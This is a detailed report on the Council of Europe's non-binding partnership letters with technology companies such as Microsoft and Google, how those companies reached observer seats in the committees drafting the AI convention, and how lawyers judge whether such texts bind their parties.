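# Non-binding partnership agreements between intergovernmental bodies and technology firms on standard-setting

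## What these agreements are and how an intergovernmental body makes a standard

Intergovernmental bodies such as the Council of Europe and UNESCO sign agreements with technology companies that create no legal duty to do what they describe. Some of these agreements bring the companies into the committees where governments write international rules on technology. The best-documented case is the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. In November 2017 its Secretary General exchanged letters with Microsoft, seven other technology companies and six associations. Starting two years later, Microsoft's representatives attended the first four plenary meetings of CAHAI, the committee that prepared the organisation's treaty on artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe calls the scheme its Digital Partnership, and its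 overview of the scheme lists those meetings under "Binding standard setting" (Council of Europe, 2022).

An intergovernmental body is an organisation whose members are states and which acts through their representatives. Examples include the Council of Europe, the OECD and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In this report, a standard is any rule or guidance such a body adopts, whether a treaty, a recommendation to states, a guidance document or a technical specification. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott, 2000) describes standards as a way for states and private actors to coordinate and limit behaviour. A manufacturer mostly gains from a good result when engineers coordinate on a common file format. But if a company helps governments draft limits on what companies may do with personal data, the text will restrict its own conduct. Much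 of the Council of Europe's digital work sets limits of this kind.

### From mandate to ratification

A standard starts with a mandate from the member states. At the Council of Europe, they act through the Committee of Ministers, which consists of the foreign ministers and, for everyday business, their deputies in Strasbourg. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), the Secretary General presents terms of reference for each committee and the ministers approve them. The terms set the committee's task, its deadline and who may attend. A committee called CAI, which succeeded CAHAI in 2022, was responsible for the AI treaty (the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law). In the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), the ministers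 told it to negotiate a legal framework that could include a binding instrument, to base the framework on the organisation's human rights standards, to keep it "conducive to innovation", and to finish by 15 November 2023. Governments therefore settle a good deal before drafting begins. In this case, a delegation that wanted lighter duties on industry could already cite the phrase "conducive to innovation".

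Each member state then sends at least one official to the committee and has one vote. Others may attend, and can usually speak or submit text, but cannot vote. The rules divide them into "participants" (mostly other public bodies) and "observers", which include companies. In CAHAI, those without a vote outnumbered those with one. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) gives a total of 129 representatives, with 47 member states, 26 internet companies and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations among those involved. Far fewer companies attended the meetings. The 2022 overview lists between one and four companies or associations at each of the five plenary meetings it covers.

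Observers cannot vote, but they can still influence a committee's work. They receive documents on the same basis as members and can attend meetings that are closed to the public. They can also propose wording, which the committee can vote on if a member state sponsors it. Voting matters less in an ad hoc committee such as CAI, because these committees vote only on procedural questions. On other matters they seek a unanimous recommendation and, if they cannot reach one, report the majority view and the dissents. A government can therefore prevent a unanimous recommendation by withholding its agreement, which a company cannot do.

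The committee works out the wording partly in the plenary, the meeting of the full committee, and partly in a drafting group, a smaller meeting it may set up to negotiate the text. A seat in the plenary does not guarantee a seat in the drafting group. CAI worked from what it called a Zero Draft. *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a worldwide business organisation, says the committee took comments on that draft before and during its September 2022 meeting.

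Committees tend to consult outsiders while they draft. In December 2020, the security firm Kaspersky and EuroISPA, a federation of internet providers' associations, sent written comments on another committee's draft protocol to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. Apple and Google also took part in a further round in May 2021. Committees can also hold hearings with outside experts or publish a draft for anyone to comment on, as the Council of Europe did with a recommendation on hate speech in the summer of 2021.

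CAI finished the AI convention in March 2024, four months after its original deadline. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May and set 5 September as the date it would open for signature, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Adoption alone does not bind any government. A government signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, but takes on the full duties only once it has ratified the treaty, usually with its parliament's approval, and the treaty has entered into force. This can take years. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). A month earlier, at the first meeting of CDNET, which replaced CAI in January 2026, the organisation's director general for human rights was still urging delegations to work towards ratification so that the convention could enter into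 force.

Guidance does not go through this last stage. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) assigned the same committee two main texts, the convention and a "legally non-binding" method, called HUDERIA, for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States do not ratify HUDERIA, and ministries, agencies and companies can choose whether to use it. CDNET now has instructions to build an online platform for collecting examples of its use.

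### The status of the letter and the status of the treaty

An agreement with a company can differ in legal status from the standard the company helps to draft. The exchange of letters (two matching letters with a common annex of conditions) is non-binding, meaning it creates no legal duty for its parties, and the annex states that neither side has to support anything the other does. The AI convention is binding on the states that ratify it. In the CAI mandate, the ministers listed "Council of Europe partner internet companies" among the observers, so a non-binding letter led to observer status where governments were writing a treaty.

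The letter does not give a company a right to that seat. The Committee of Ministers decides case by case which companies may join which bodies, and it can change its decisions. The mandate for 2026 and 2027, set out in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), no longer mentions partner companies. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026) for CDNET's first plenary includes no large technology company. Three partners did attend: the International Chamber of Commerce, the engineers' association IEEE and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. The secretariat listed the chamber and IEEE under "civil society", and the Internet Society among the civil society groups applying for observer status.

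Neither text binds the company. A treaty places duties on states, and those duties reach companies, if at all, through the laws that governments pass to comply. A company can therefore help word a duty that a national law will impose on it years later, without taking on any legal obligation in the meantime.

Sometimes neither a company's participation nor the resulting guidance is binding. In February 2019, Google was the only company recorded at the first meeting of a working group on partnerships between schools and private firms, which was preparing an initial draft of guidelines. Nobody would have a legal duty to follow them, but such guidelines can still matter a great deal to the firms involved. An education ministry may well copy them into its contracts, so a company that sells to schools has reason to care about the wording.

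### What each side wants

The Council of Europe is open about its reasons for these partnerships. Governments are responsible for protecting human rights online, but companies "provide and control the digital infrastructure", according to the 2022 overview, and rules that ignore how the infrastructure works are unlikely to have much effect. The organisation also wants the private sector's experience for its standard-setting, and uses that as a criterion when it ranks the activities in the partnership's workplan. This need is plausible, since for 2022 the ministers budgeted one and a half secretariat posts for CAI, a committee that was to negotiate a treaty on a fast-moving technology. The Council of Europe also wants visibility, and in the same overview it describes positioning itself as a platform that steers the wider debate on AI. There is less evidence of a financial motive. The annex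 to the letters provides for no payment, and observers cover their own travel, although joint reports and co-organised conferences could save the organisation some money on a small budget.

The Council of Europe lists six benefits for companies on its partnership page. A partner can raise public trust by affirming its commitment to human rights. It can learn how the organisation's legal frameworks operate, get help with its own social responsibility programmes, and find out what governments expect in markets where it has no office yet. It gains access to a network of member states, observer states and civil society groups that serves as an "early warning system" for new legal and human rights issues. It can also join the discussions that shape recommendations and legal instruments. In a 2024 leaflet, the Council of Europe says partnership lets companies "work alongside governments on digital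 policies".

This is promotional copy, so it shows what the organisation thinks companies want, not why they sign. A business body's own papers are better evidence of that. In ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the chamber announced that it would share the draft convention with its members as the text developed, to "collectively consider where engagement and input might be necessary". Early warning and influence are hard to separate here, because a company that reads a clause more than a year before any government signs the treaty has time to argue against it, in Strasbourg or in the capitals where delegates get their instructions.

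### Why governments and organisations choose soft forms

Scholars of international relations grade legal arrangements on three scales: how strongly they bind the parties, how precise their wording is, and how far they delegate interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. Hard law scores high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the many weaker combinations, so even a binding treaty can be fairly soft if its terms are vague and no court applies them.

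Hard law makes a government's promises more believable because breaking them has more serious consequences, but it also slows negotiations and leaves governments less freedom to act. Soft law is easier to agree on, intrudes less on sovereignty, and gives states with different interests a text they can all accept. It also leaves room to adjust when nobody knows how a problem will develop. This matters for AI, as CAI was discussing its Zero Draft two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, soft law does not always prepare the way for hard law. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) treats the two as alternatives, complements and antagonists. The possibility of antagonism matters when companies are involved, because a firm that dislikes a coming treaty has a reason to prefer voluntary guidance instead.

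All this helps explain why a standard may be soft. The agreement with the company is also soft because the organisation has no authority over the company. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two ways of governing through third parties. In delegation, a governor grants authority to an agent on conditions, monitors the agent, and can take the authority back. In orchestration, the governor enlists an intermediary that joins voluntarily because it shares the goal, and can steer it only by offering support such as money, guidance or public endorsement. The Council of Europe endorses its partners in this way by letting them use its logo. It can also withdraw its support quickly. On 4 March 2022, two days after the Committee of Ministers suspended Russia, the Secretary General ended the agreement with the Russian bank Sberbank by letter.

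Abbott and colleagues argue that intergovernmental organisations have particular reasons to orchestrate: their treaties restrict what they may do, their budgets are small, and their member states watch them closely. A formal grant of authority often needs advance approval, which gives any reluctant government a chance to block it. The case studies in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), edited by the same four scholars, found that states often welcome orchestration as a way to get governance without creating strong institutions. However, the organisation gives up control. In *The Spectrum of International Institutions*, Abbott and Snidal call the general problem the "Governor's Dilemma", a trade-off between controlling intermediaries and having competent ones.

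Large technology companies do not fit this theory well. It assumes that an orchestrator chooses partners for their goals and tolerates their weaknesses, so the typical failure is a willing partner who cannot do the job. The arrangement then becomes mostly a show of governance, which Abbott and colleagues call "bluewashing" when the United Nations is the orchestrator. A company like Microsoft or Google has the competence, but the organisation cannot be sure that the company shares its goal, and has no contract to enforce if it does not. Often the company is also the party whose conduct the standard is supposed to change. Abbott and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in early modern states, which relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes and had trouble taxing the notables themselves.

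They argue that, where delegation is not a real option, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all, and that even a fairly ineffective arrangement may then be the best one available. This is a reasonable defence of signing letters with companies, but a weaker one of seating them in a drafting committee, because the governments there can already make binding rules and could take a company's evidence in writing or at a hearing instead.

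## What the agreements say and what "non-binding" means in law

The annex to the Council of Europe's letters sets out the terms of the Digital Partnership in ten clauses over less than two pages, with a blank for the partner's name. Clauses 1 to 3 are a preamble on the organisation's aims and its internet strategy. Clauses 4 to 10 describe what the two sides intend to do.

### The annex, clause by clause

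In Clause 4, which sets out the purpose, the parties state that they want more dialogue and intend to "explore ways to respect" internet users' rights and freedoms, in line with Council of Europe conventions. A company can meet this commitment by attending meetings, whereas anyone could compare its conduct with a promise to respect users' rights under those conventions.

Clause 5, on access to committees, extends the organisation's committee rules to companies, with the necessary changes, and adds a sentence on the ministers' case-by-case admission of companies. That sentence is missing from the version that the Council of Europe (2021) issued in June of that year, which also cites an older resolution on committees. The addition probably changed little in law, since the ministers already have this power under the newer resolution, but it did remove a possible misunderstanding. The 2021 document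 also included an assurance, absent from the 2022 overview, that partners would be "fully involved" in CAHAI's work through its consultations. A company that read the assurance beside the older clause might have thought that the letter gave it a committee seat.

Under clause 6, the parties agree to share information, exchange views and best practices and, "where appropriate", form partnerships "in various fields". The clause does not name the fields, but when the first companies signed in 2017, the Council of Europe listed some areas to explore, including the protection of children against sexual exploitation and abuse, and freedom of expression on the services of internet intermediaries. Clause 6 also does not specify what information the parties must share, so a platform does not have to reveal how it moderates content or the results of its own product tests. The annex has no confidentiality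 clause, which suggests that neither side expected to hand over anything very sensitive.

Under Clause 7, the parties assess the arrangement "at regular intervals", but the clause sets no interval or criteria, and nobody has to publish the result. According to the Council of Europe, the parties jointly reviewed the framework at an event in June 2019, and the organisation consulted partners on a new workplan in February 2022. Both times the parties were discussing their own cooperation, so outsiders can learn little from these reviews about whether any company changed its behaviour.

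The most concrete benefit for a company is in clause 8, where the Council of Europe authorises the partner to use its official logo to publicise the collaboration. The partner must follow the organisation's visual identity guidelines and get further agreement before using the logo for later projects. No condition concerns how the partner treats its users. Under the same clause, each side will acknowledge the other's work where relevant. Under clause 10, each side names a liaison person as the first point of contact, but staff working on a specific activity may deal with each other directly if they keep that person informed.

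Under Clause 9, however, neither party has to "take part in, contribute to or in any other way support" the other's activities. A partner can ignore an invitation to a consultation, and the organisation can decline to back a partner's campaign. The organisation's workplan uses stronger wording, since it is meant to list the activities where partners' cooperation is "desirable and expected", but a partner that does not take part does not breach the agreement.

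### What the annex leaves out

A partner takes on no duty concerning its products, its use of personal data or its AI systems. It does not have to report on anything, and it faces no stated penalty for acting against the values in the preamble. The annex has no rules on conflicts of interest, even though clause 5 anticipates companies sitting on committees that write rules for their own industry. It also does not cover money, duration, termination, governing law or dispute settlement.

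The text contains little detail for a relationship that the Council of Europe itself considers important. Juncher (2025), the Council's director of security, integrity and rule of law, called many businesses "systemic players" that shape nearly every part of daily life in *Council of Europe Business and Human Rights Forum*, and warned that new technologies can harm human rights without clear safeguards.

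The text says little about conduct partly because very different signatories had to agree to it. The first fourteen included Apple, several telecoms operators, an alliance of small digital firms and the Global Network Initiative, a non-profit that works against internet censorship. A duty on content moderation that suited Facebook would make no sense for an association of mobile operators. But this only partly justifies the lack of duties, since a duty to publish a short annual account of the cooperation, or to declare interests before joining a committee, would have suited them all.

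### Bilateral agreements with Microsoft and Google

An agreement with a single company can be more specific, and Microsoft had signed such agreements well before 2017. It had worked with the Council of Europe on a cybercrime project since 2006. In December 2013 the Council of Europe (2013) announced an agreement for Microsoft to contribute to a successor project, Cybercrime@Octopus, which would help countries apply the existing Budapest Convention and strengthen data protection. The planned activities ran from 2014 to 2016 and included annual conferences.

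Microsoft entered a five-year partnership with the UN Human Rights Office in May 2017 and agreed to provide a $5 million grant, according to its *Technology for human rights* (2017). Outsiders can at least check later whether a company paid a stated sum within a stated period. But a grant also raises a concern that the Council of Europe's letters do not, because an office that depends on a company's money may find it harder to criticise that company.

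In early October 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced that it had signed a "framework cooperation agreement" with Microsoft to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the age of AI. Daws (2026) reported that it was signed in Strasbourg and described its subject as AI and "responsible technological development". The agreement's text does not appear to be public.

The new agreement can therefore be compared with the 2017 letter mainly on scope, and it looks broader. The annex's purpose clause is about the rights of internet users, whereas the 2026 agreement covers all three of the organisation's core values and focuses on AI. Because the new agreement is with one company, the two sides could also have negotiated terms that would not fit a common annex. These might be duties of conduct or the provision of free software and training. The public cannot tell which, nor whether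 money changes hands, how long the agreement lasts, who reviews it or whether it replaces the earlier letter.

Under the organisation's rules, the Committee of Ministers controls who sits in the committees, whatever the agreement contains on standard-setting. Its mandate for CDNET in 2026 and 2027 does not mention partner companies, so signing the agreement cannot by itself have given Microsoft a seat on CDNET. The agreement could still have promised the company early consultation or regular meetings with the secretariat, which may be nearly as useful to a company that wants to influence a text.

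The annex to the letters is published, which is an advantage. If the Council of Europe is moving from common letters to individual agreements, the arrangements may become more precise but less open. The Council could keep them open by putting the texts online.

The Council of Europe's partnership with Google has the same weakness, although the announcement is more detailed. On 19 December 2025 the Council reported a memorandum of understanding on digital citizenship education, which means teaching people to use digital technology safely and responsibly. Google contributes existing education programmes, such as "Be Internet Awesome" and "Experience AI". The two sides plan to offer resources to schools, parents and teachers, organise events together and support the Council's education road map for 2027 to 2031. The announcement describes the arrangement as having "no financial obligations".

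The arrangement benefits Google commercially even though it involves no payment, because Google gets help bringing its materials to schools across 46 countries, with an intergovernmental body's endorsement. The announcement mentions no role in writing standards, but in 2019 Google attended the first meeting of the working group on guidelines for partnerships between schools and private firms. The company has therefore been involved in both preparing guidance on such partnerships and delivering teaching materials.

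### How lawyers tell a binding text from a non-binding one

The phrase "non-binding" does not appear in the annex, and a text's label does not settle whether it is legally binding. The Council of Europe itself calls the letter with Sberbank an "agreement" that it "terminated". To decide whether a text is binding, lawyers look first at who the parties are and then at what they intended.

The International Law Commission, a body of 34 jurists that helps the UN General Assembly develop and codify international law, took up the topic of "non-legally binding international agreements" in 2023, with the French jurist Mathias Forteau as special rapporteur. It is studying how to distinguish such texts from treaties and what legal effects they can have. Some governments object to the topic's title because they use the word "agreement" only for binding texts, and would prefer "instruments".

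The Commission's work covers texts between states, between states and intergovernmental organisations, and between such organisations, so it excludes the Council of Europe's letters to companies. This limit follows from what a treaty is. A company can hold rights under a treaty, but it cannot normally conclude one. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company* case (1952), the United Kingdom argued that Iran's oil concession to a British company was also a treaty between the two governments. The International Court of Justice disagreed and treated it as a contract between a government and a foreign corporation. An agreement with Microsoft is therefore either a contract of some kind or a text with no legal force of its own, and the Commission's criteria apply to it only by analogy.

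The criteria are still helpful. To judge whether the parties intended to be bound, the International Court of Justice looks at what they wrote and did, and gives little weight to what one of them later claims to have meant. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), it held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers were a binding agreement because they listed commitments that the two states had accepted. Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never intended to make such an agreement, but the Court found it unnecessary to consider his intentions.

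Wording is usually the best evidence of whether an agreement is meant to bind. British government guidance tells officials to write "shall", "agree" and "enter into force" in a treaty, and "will", "decide" and "come into effect" in a memorandum meant to be non-binding. The annex uses some treaty language, since it calls the two sides "parties", has them "agree" to share information and provides that they "shall" assess the arrangement. A careful drafter who wanted to exclude legal effect would have avoided these words or expressly said that the annex had none. The substance, however, suggests that the annex is not binding, because a court could hardly enforce a promise to exchange views, and clause 9 removes any duty to support the other side's activities.

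Registration is a weaker sign that an agreement is binding. Under the UN Charter, member states must register their treaties with the United Nations. In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the International Court of Justice found that a memorandum of understanding was a treaty, noting among other things that Kenya had registered it and that it had a clause on entry into force. In *Qatar v. Bahrain*, however, late registration did not affect the agreement's validity. An agreement with a company is not a treaty and does not belong in the register, so its absence does not show whether it is binding.

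A clause on disputes suggests that the parties expected to have legal rights they might need to enforce. The annex has no such clause, and this matters more than it would between two companies, because the Council of Europe has immunity from national courts unless the Committee of Ministers waives it. The organisation's agreement on privileges and immunities provides for arbitration of disputes with its suppliers, but a partner company has no comparable route. To win a claim against a partner company, the organisation would have to persuade a national court that the annex was a contract and that the company had broken a definite term of it.

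Under national contract law, whether an agreement is binding also depends on whether the parties intended to create legal relations. In the English case of *Rose and Frank v. Crompton*, three paper companies had signed an arrangement with a clause declaring that it was not a legal agreement. In 1925 the House of Lords upheld the clause, but held that the orders the companies had placed and accepted under the arrangement were binding contracts. Similarly, a framework agreement with a technology company might not be binding, while a later grant or software licence under it would be.

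The way Sberbank's participation ended supports the usual reading that the letters are non-binding. The Secretary General ended it with immediate effect, as one would expect if either side can end the arrangement at any time. When a treaty has no termination clause, a party often cannot leave at all, and where it can, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires twelve months' notice. The circumstances were exceptional, so this is only modest evidence. On balance the letters are non-binding, and only the permission to use the logo clearly has legal effect.

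### What a non-binding text can still do

That permission has an effect because international rules on trademarks protect the names and emblems of intergovernmental organisations. Without it, a company that put the Council of Europe's logo on its website could face a complaint. Clause 8 gives the company a defence while the permission lasts.

The letter has a more important effect through other texts that build on it. In CAI's case, the ministers' mandate made the letter a qualification for observer status. Legal tests limited to the letter do not capture this effect. *Assessing challenges*, the current page of the Council of Europe's scheme, says that "a multilateral partnership" was "pivotal" in shaping the AI convention. The page is promotional, and its claim does not show which words any company changed. But it would be odd to treat the letters as inconsequential when the organisation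 gives partnership so much credit for a binding treaty.

Consumer law can also give non-binding promises legal weight. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a company that advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks it may be misleading consumers. This applies only if the commitment is firm and verifiable. A promise to "explore ways" to respect rights would almost certainly fail that test, but a promise to carry out and publish an impact assessment before each product launch might pass. Vague drafting therefore protects a company against its own customers as well as the other party to the agreement.

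Signing an agreement also puts a company's reputation at stake. A company that has appeared publicly with the Secretary General has more to lose from a human rights scandal, and critics can quote the agreement it signed. How much this pressure achieves is an empirical question, and it depends on whether the text contains anything specific enough to quote.

### Other forms, and a contrast

Companies also sign pledges, which are lists of promises about their own conduct, as eight companies did with UNESCO in 2024. A pledge can be more demanding than an exchange of letters without being more binding, because it covers what the company does with its technology as well as how the two sides cooperate. A seat on a business council, such as UNESCO's council of companies on AI ethics, gives a firm a regular channel for advice, but not normally a right to take part in negotiations between governments.

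Unlike a non-binding partnership agreement, sector membership of the ITU is based on treaties between its member states. These treaties, the ITU's Constitution and Convention, allow companies to join one of its three sectors, such as the standardisation sector, which writes technical standards for telecommunications. A company applies with the approval of the member state concerned and pays an annual contribution, normally at least 31,800 Swiss francs in the standardisation sector. In return it may submit proposals, supply chairs for meetings and take part in adopting the sector's technical recommendations, but governments keep control of the treaties and the budget.

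The company is not a party to those treaties, but they set out its rights, so a committee cannot exclude it by leaving it off the next mandate, as the ministers in Strasbourg could do with CAI's partner companies. The recommendations it helps write and adopt at the ITU are mostly voluntary, whereas CAI's partner companies had an opportunity to influence a binding standard.

| Form | Example | Money and duration | Role in standard-setting | Legal position |
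|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of letters | Council of Europe's Digital Partnership, since 2017 | No payment clause and no fixed term | Ministers may admit a partner to a committee as an observer | Non-binding, apart from the permission to use the logo |
| Memorandum of understanding | Council of Europe and Google, 2025 | No financial obligations; term not announced | None announced | Depends on the text, whatever the title; probably non-binding here |
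| Bilateral framework agreement | Council of Europe and Microsoft, 2026 | Not public | Not public; ministers still control committee seats | Unclear without the text; later project contracts could bind |
| Signed pledge | UNESCO and eight companies, 2024 | Usually no payment | None from the pledge itself | Usually non-binding; firm promises may matter in consumer law |
| Seat on a business council | UNESCO's business council on AI ethics | Depends on the council | Advice and discussion | Usually no right to a seat in negotiations |
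| Sector membership | ITU | Annual contribution for as long as the company is a member | Proposals, chairs and a part in adopting technical recommendations | Rights and duties rest on treaties between states |

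## Who the partners are and how they reach the drafting committees

The Digital Partnership began with a four-year internet governance strategy, which the Committee of Ministers adopted on 30 March 2016. In it, the ministers called for more dialogue with internet and telecommunications companies. They were worried about online extremism, abuse and crime, and about the effects of digital technology on the media and democracy. After consultations with companies, Thorbjørn Jagland, then Secretary General, exchanged letters with the first fourteen partners on 8 November 2017, during the organisation's World Forum for Democracy in Strasbourg.

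### How the partnership grew

The eight companies in that first group were Apple, Deutsche Telekom, Facebook, Google, Kaspersky, Microsoft, Orange and Telefónica. Five of the six associations represent businesses: the Computer & Communications Industry Association in Washington; DigitalEurope and the European Digital SME Alliance in Brussels; ETNO, which represents European telecoms operators; and GSMA, which represents mobile operators worldwide. The sixth is the Global Network Initiative, whose sponsors include companies, non-profits and universities.

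Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, and EuroISPA joined on 23 May 2018. Nobody else signed until the organisation took up AI. In its 2022 overview, the Council of Europe explains that CAHAI attracted companies interested in standards for digital systems in general, whereas earlier cooperation had mostly concerned single subjects such as cybercrime or data protection. This explanation fits only some of the five partners that signed on 6 February 2020. Intel, IEEE and Element AI (a Canadian developer that ServiceNow bought later that year) had an obvious interest in an AI treaty, but the interest is less obvious for RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and neighbouring regions, and for ICCO, an association of public relations consultancies.

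AT&T signed in April 2020, and BT, IBM and the Internet Society signed that November. The Russian bank Sberbank joined in 2021 and lost its place the following year. ICC and the LEGO Group, the last to join, signed on 28 June 2022 and met the member states' delegations straight after the ceremony, according to the Council of Europe (2022).

That brought the total to 27, and the scheme's web page, the Council of Europe's *Digital Partnership*, still listed the same names in August 2026. So no new partners joined for four years, which included the release of ChatGPT and nearly all of the negotiation of the AI convention. The organisation signed other agreements with companies in 2025 and 2026, including Google and Microsoft, but those two were already partners.

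### Who is on the list and who is missing

The 2022 overview divides the 25 partners at the time into 15 companies, 7 associations of companies and 3 professional associations. Only 14 of the named partners are firms, however, so the organisation probably counted one of the 11 membership bodies as a company. Thirteen of the 25 partners came from the United States, and four were associations based in Belgium to be near the EU institutions.

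The list reflects the internet industry of 2017 more than today's AI industry. Telecoms operators and their associations make up about a quarter of it. It includes Google, Microsoft and Meta, which train large AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which are among the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Amazon, TikTok, X and all companies based in China are also missing.

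However, a company can reach the organisation without a letter. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, commented on the draft cybercrime protocol in May 2021. Sony took part in side events at two CAHAI plenaries, including an event on service robots. The secretariat sent TikTok and Twitter a questionnaire for a study of online human trafficking, and LEGO joined a consultation on education nine months before it signed. A letter adds a standing relationship, including access to a restricted online workspace and, in CAHAI and CAI, observer status.

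### Joining and leaving

The Secretary General signs the letters, but the secretariat first presents the candidates to TC-INF, a group in which member states' delegations discuss information policy. It presented five candidates on 7 July 2020, for example. The 2022 overview refers to submitting or introducing candidates and mentions no vote, so it is unclear whether one government could stop a signature, though a Secretary General would probably not sign over an open objection. Neither the overview nor the annex to the letters gives criteria for admission or requires candidates to show a good human rights record or explain which draft standards they hope to influence.

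Admission can be slow. The secretariat introduced ICC to the group in March 2021 and LEGO in October, and both signed in June 2022. The group had been considering Thales, a French defence, aerospace and digital security company, since November 2020, and the organisation expected Thales to sign at the same ceremony. It did not sign then and is not on the current list of partners.

Partners also use TC-INF to talk to governments. In May 2018, eight partners and the delegations discussed how to implement a recommendation on the responsibilities of internet intermediaries, such as search engines and social networks. In February 2020, seven existing partners attended the meeting that welcomed the five new ones. These contacts are valuable to a company because the delegations belong to the permanent missions in Strasbourg that approve committee mandates and adopt finished texts.

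The overview lists only one departure, Sberbank's on 4 March 2022, which followed Russia's suspension from the organisation. The bank had helped to prepare Russia's national AI strategy and had been a partner for about a year or less. According to the overview, it was among the first Russian entities under sanctions. Kaspersky, also based in Moscow, remained a partner. Because the ground for Sberbank's departure was the Russian government's conduct, the case does not show what a company would have to do to its own users to lose its partnership.

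### From a letter to a seat

A partner needs a place in a committee to take part in drafting. Resolution CM/Res(2021)3, which took effect in January 2022, sets the rules for these places, and a consolidated version governs the committees of 2024 to 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *General overview*.

Under the Council of Europe's resolution, an organisation that wants to observe a committee normally applies to the Secretary General, and the committee then decides unanimously. One government can therefore block an applicant, unless two-thirds of the committee's members ask the Committee of Ministers to decide. The ministers need a two-thirds majority of all representatives entitled to sit, currently 31 of 46. They decide politically sensitive requests themselves, by the same majority. They can also admit observers in advance when they adopt a committee's terms of reference.

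Microsoft, Google and the other partners entered the AI committees through the terms of reference, in which the ministers admitted "Council of Europe partner internet companies" as a class rather than assessing each company. CAI's terms refer to a web page for the up-to-date list, so a company that signed a letter during the negotiations would apparently have become an observer without any further decision by the committee or the ministers. This is hard to reconcile with the annex to the letters, under which the ministers decide case by case.

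The annex and the terms of reference also differ slightly on the companies' status. The annex cites the resolution's paragraph on "participants", while the terms of reference class companies as observers. This makes little difference in practice because participants and observers have much the same rights.

The secretariat sends observers the draft agenda and working papers at least 20 days before a meeting, including papers that the committee keeps from the public. A company's lawyers then have almost three weeks to prepare alternative wording and look for a government to sponsor it. But observers cannot join the bureau, the small group around the chair that helps prepare meetings and occasionally does limited drafting. Only a member can ask the committee to reopen a decision, and the request needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The resolution applies the same rules, with the necessary changes,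 to drafting committees, although CAI closed its drafting group to observers.

Unlike the ad hoc committees CAHAI and CAI, CDNET is a steering committee and can decide matters of substance by two-thirds of the votes cast. One friendly government can still bring a company's proposal to a vote there, but it has less power to hold up a text that most other governments want.

### What the mandates say about companies

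The ministers opened CAHAI to partner companies from the first meeting. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), ran from September 2019 to the end of 2021. The committee had to examine, on the basis of broad consultation, whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The terms listed partner companies as observers without further conditions. Civil society groups such as Human Rights Watch, academics and other private bodies could attend "as appropriate", but had to apply under the ordinary admission procedure.

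This advantage shrank over time. The Council of Europe mandate that took effect in 2022 kept the partner companies as observers but also named about twenty organisations already admitted to CAHAI, including AlgorithmWatch and ICC. The terms for 2024 and 2025, under which CAI finished the convention, again included the partners and named nine more organisations, including the European consumer organisation BEUC and the European Trade Union Confederation. Newcomers from civil society still had to apply. On its CAI page, the Council of Europe describes the companies as those with an exchange of letters and the civil society observers as those the committee had admitted.

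The Council of Europe's ministers removed the partner companies from CDNET's mandate for 2026 and 2027, along with the phrase "other private actors", which had covered firms without a letter. Apart from states, the only observers now listed are "interested organisations from Civil Society", which have to apply. The mandate gives no reason for the change. The ministers may have wanted a clearer line between business and public interest groups, or they may have followed a newer template, since the text refers to a 2024 guidance note on civil society participation. They may also have noticed that few companies were attending.

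### Who came to the meetings

| Meeting | Partners recorded | Civil society and similar bodies |
|---|---|---|
| CAHAI, November 2019 | ETNO, GSMA, IEEE, Microsoft | No figure |
| CAHAI, July 2020 | European Digital SME Alliance, GSMA, IEEE, Microsoft | No figure |
| CAHAI, December 2020 | IEEE, Microsoft | No figure |
| CAHAI, February 2021 | ETNO, IEEE, Microsoft | No figure |
| CAHAI, July 2021 | IEEE | No figure |
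| CAI, March 2024 | ETNO, IBM, IEEE, Telefónica (4 of 24 listed) | 20 of 31 listed, including ICC |
| CAI, November 2025 | IEEE | 8 organisations and an independent expert |
| CDNET, April 2026 | No heading for partners | 23 of 24 observers, including IEEE and ICC, and 11 of 12 applicants, including the Internet Society |

The CAHAI figures come from the 2022 overview, which covers only business and professional bodies. IEEE attended all five meetings and gave a presentation on democracy and the rule of law at the last one. Microsoft was the only company to attend in its own name.

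The official count of 26 internet companies and 17 civil society and academic bodies in CAHAI is a poor guide to the balance between the two sides. The Council of Europe's factsheet *Composition of the CAHAI* (2021) lists ETNO twice among the 26, and 11 of the 25 distinct names are associations or other membership bodies. The 17 include ICC, which represents business.

The overview lists all 25 partners as taking part in a cybercrime conference in November 2021, in the same order as the membership list, so that entry looks more like a record of invitations than of attendance. The entries for the CAHAI plenaries are more credible because they differ from meeting to meeting.

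For the AI convention, the most important attendance list is the one for March 2024, when CAI finished the text. The Council of Europe listed 24 partner companies under a separate heading and marked 20 of them, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as having no representative. ETNO sent two people, and IBM, IEEE and Telefónica sent one each. Kaspersky and LEGO were not on the list, although both are still on the partnership's own page.

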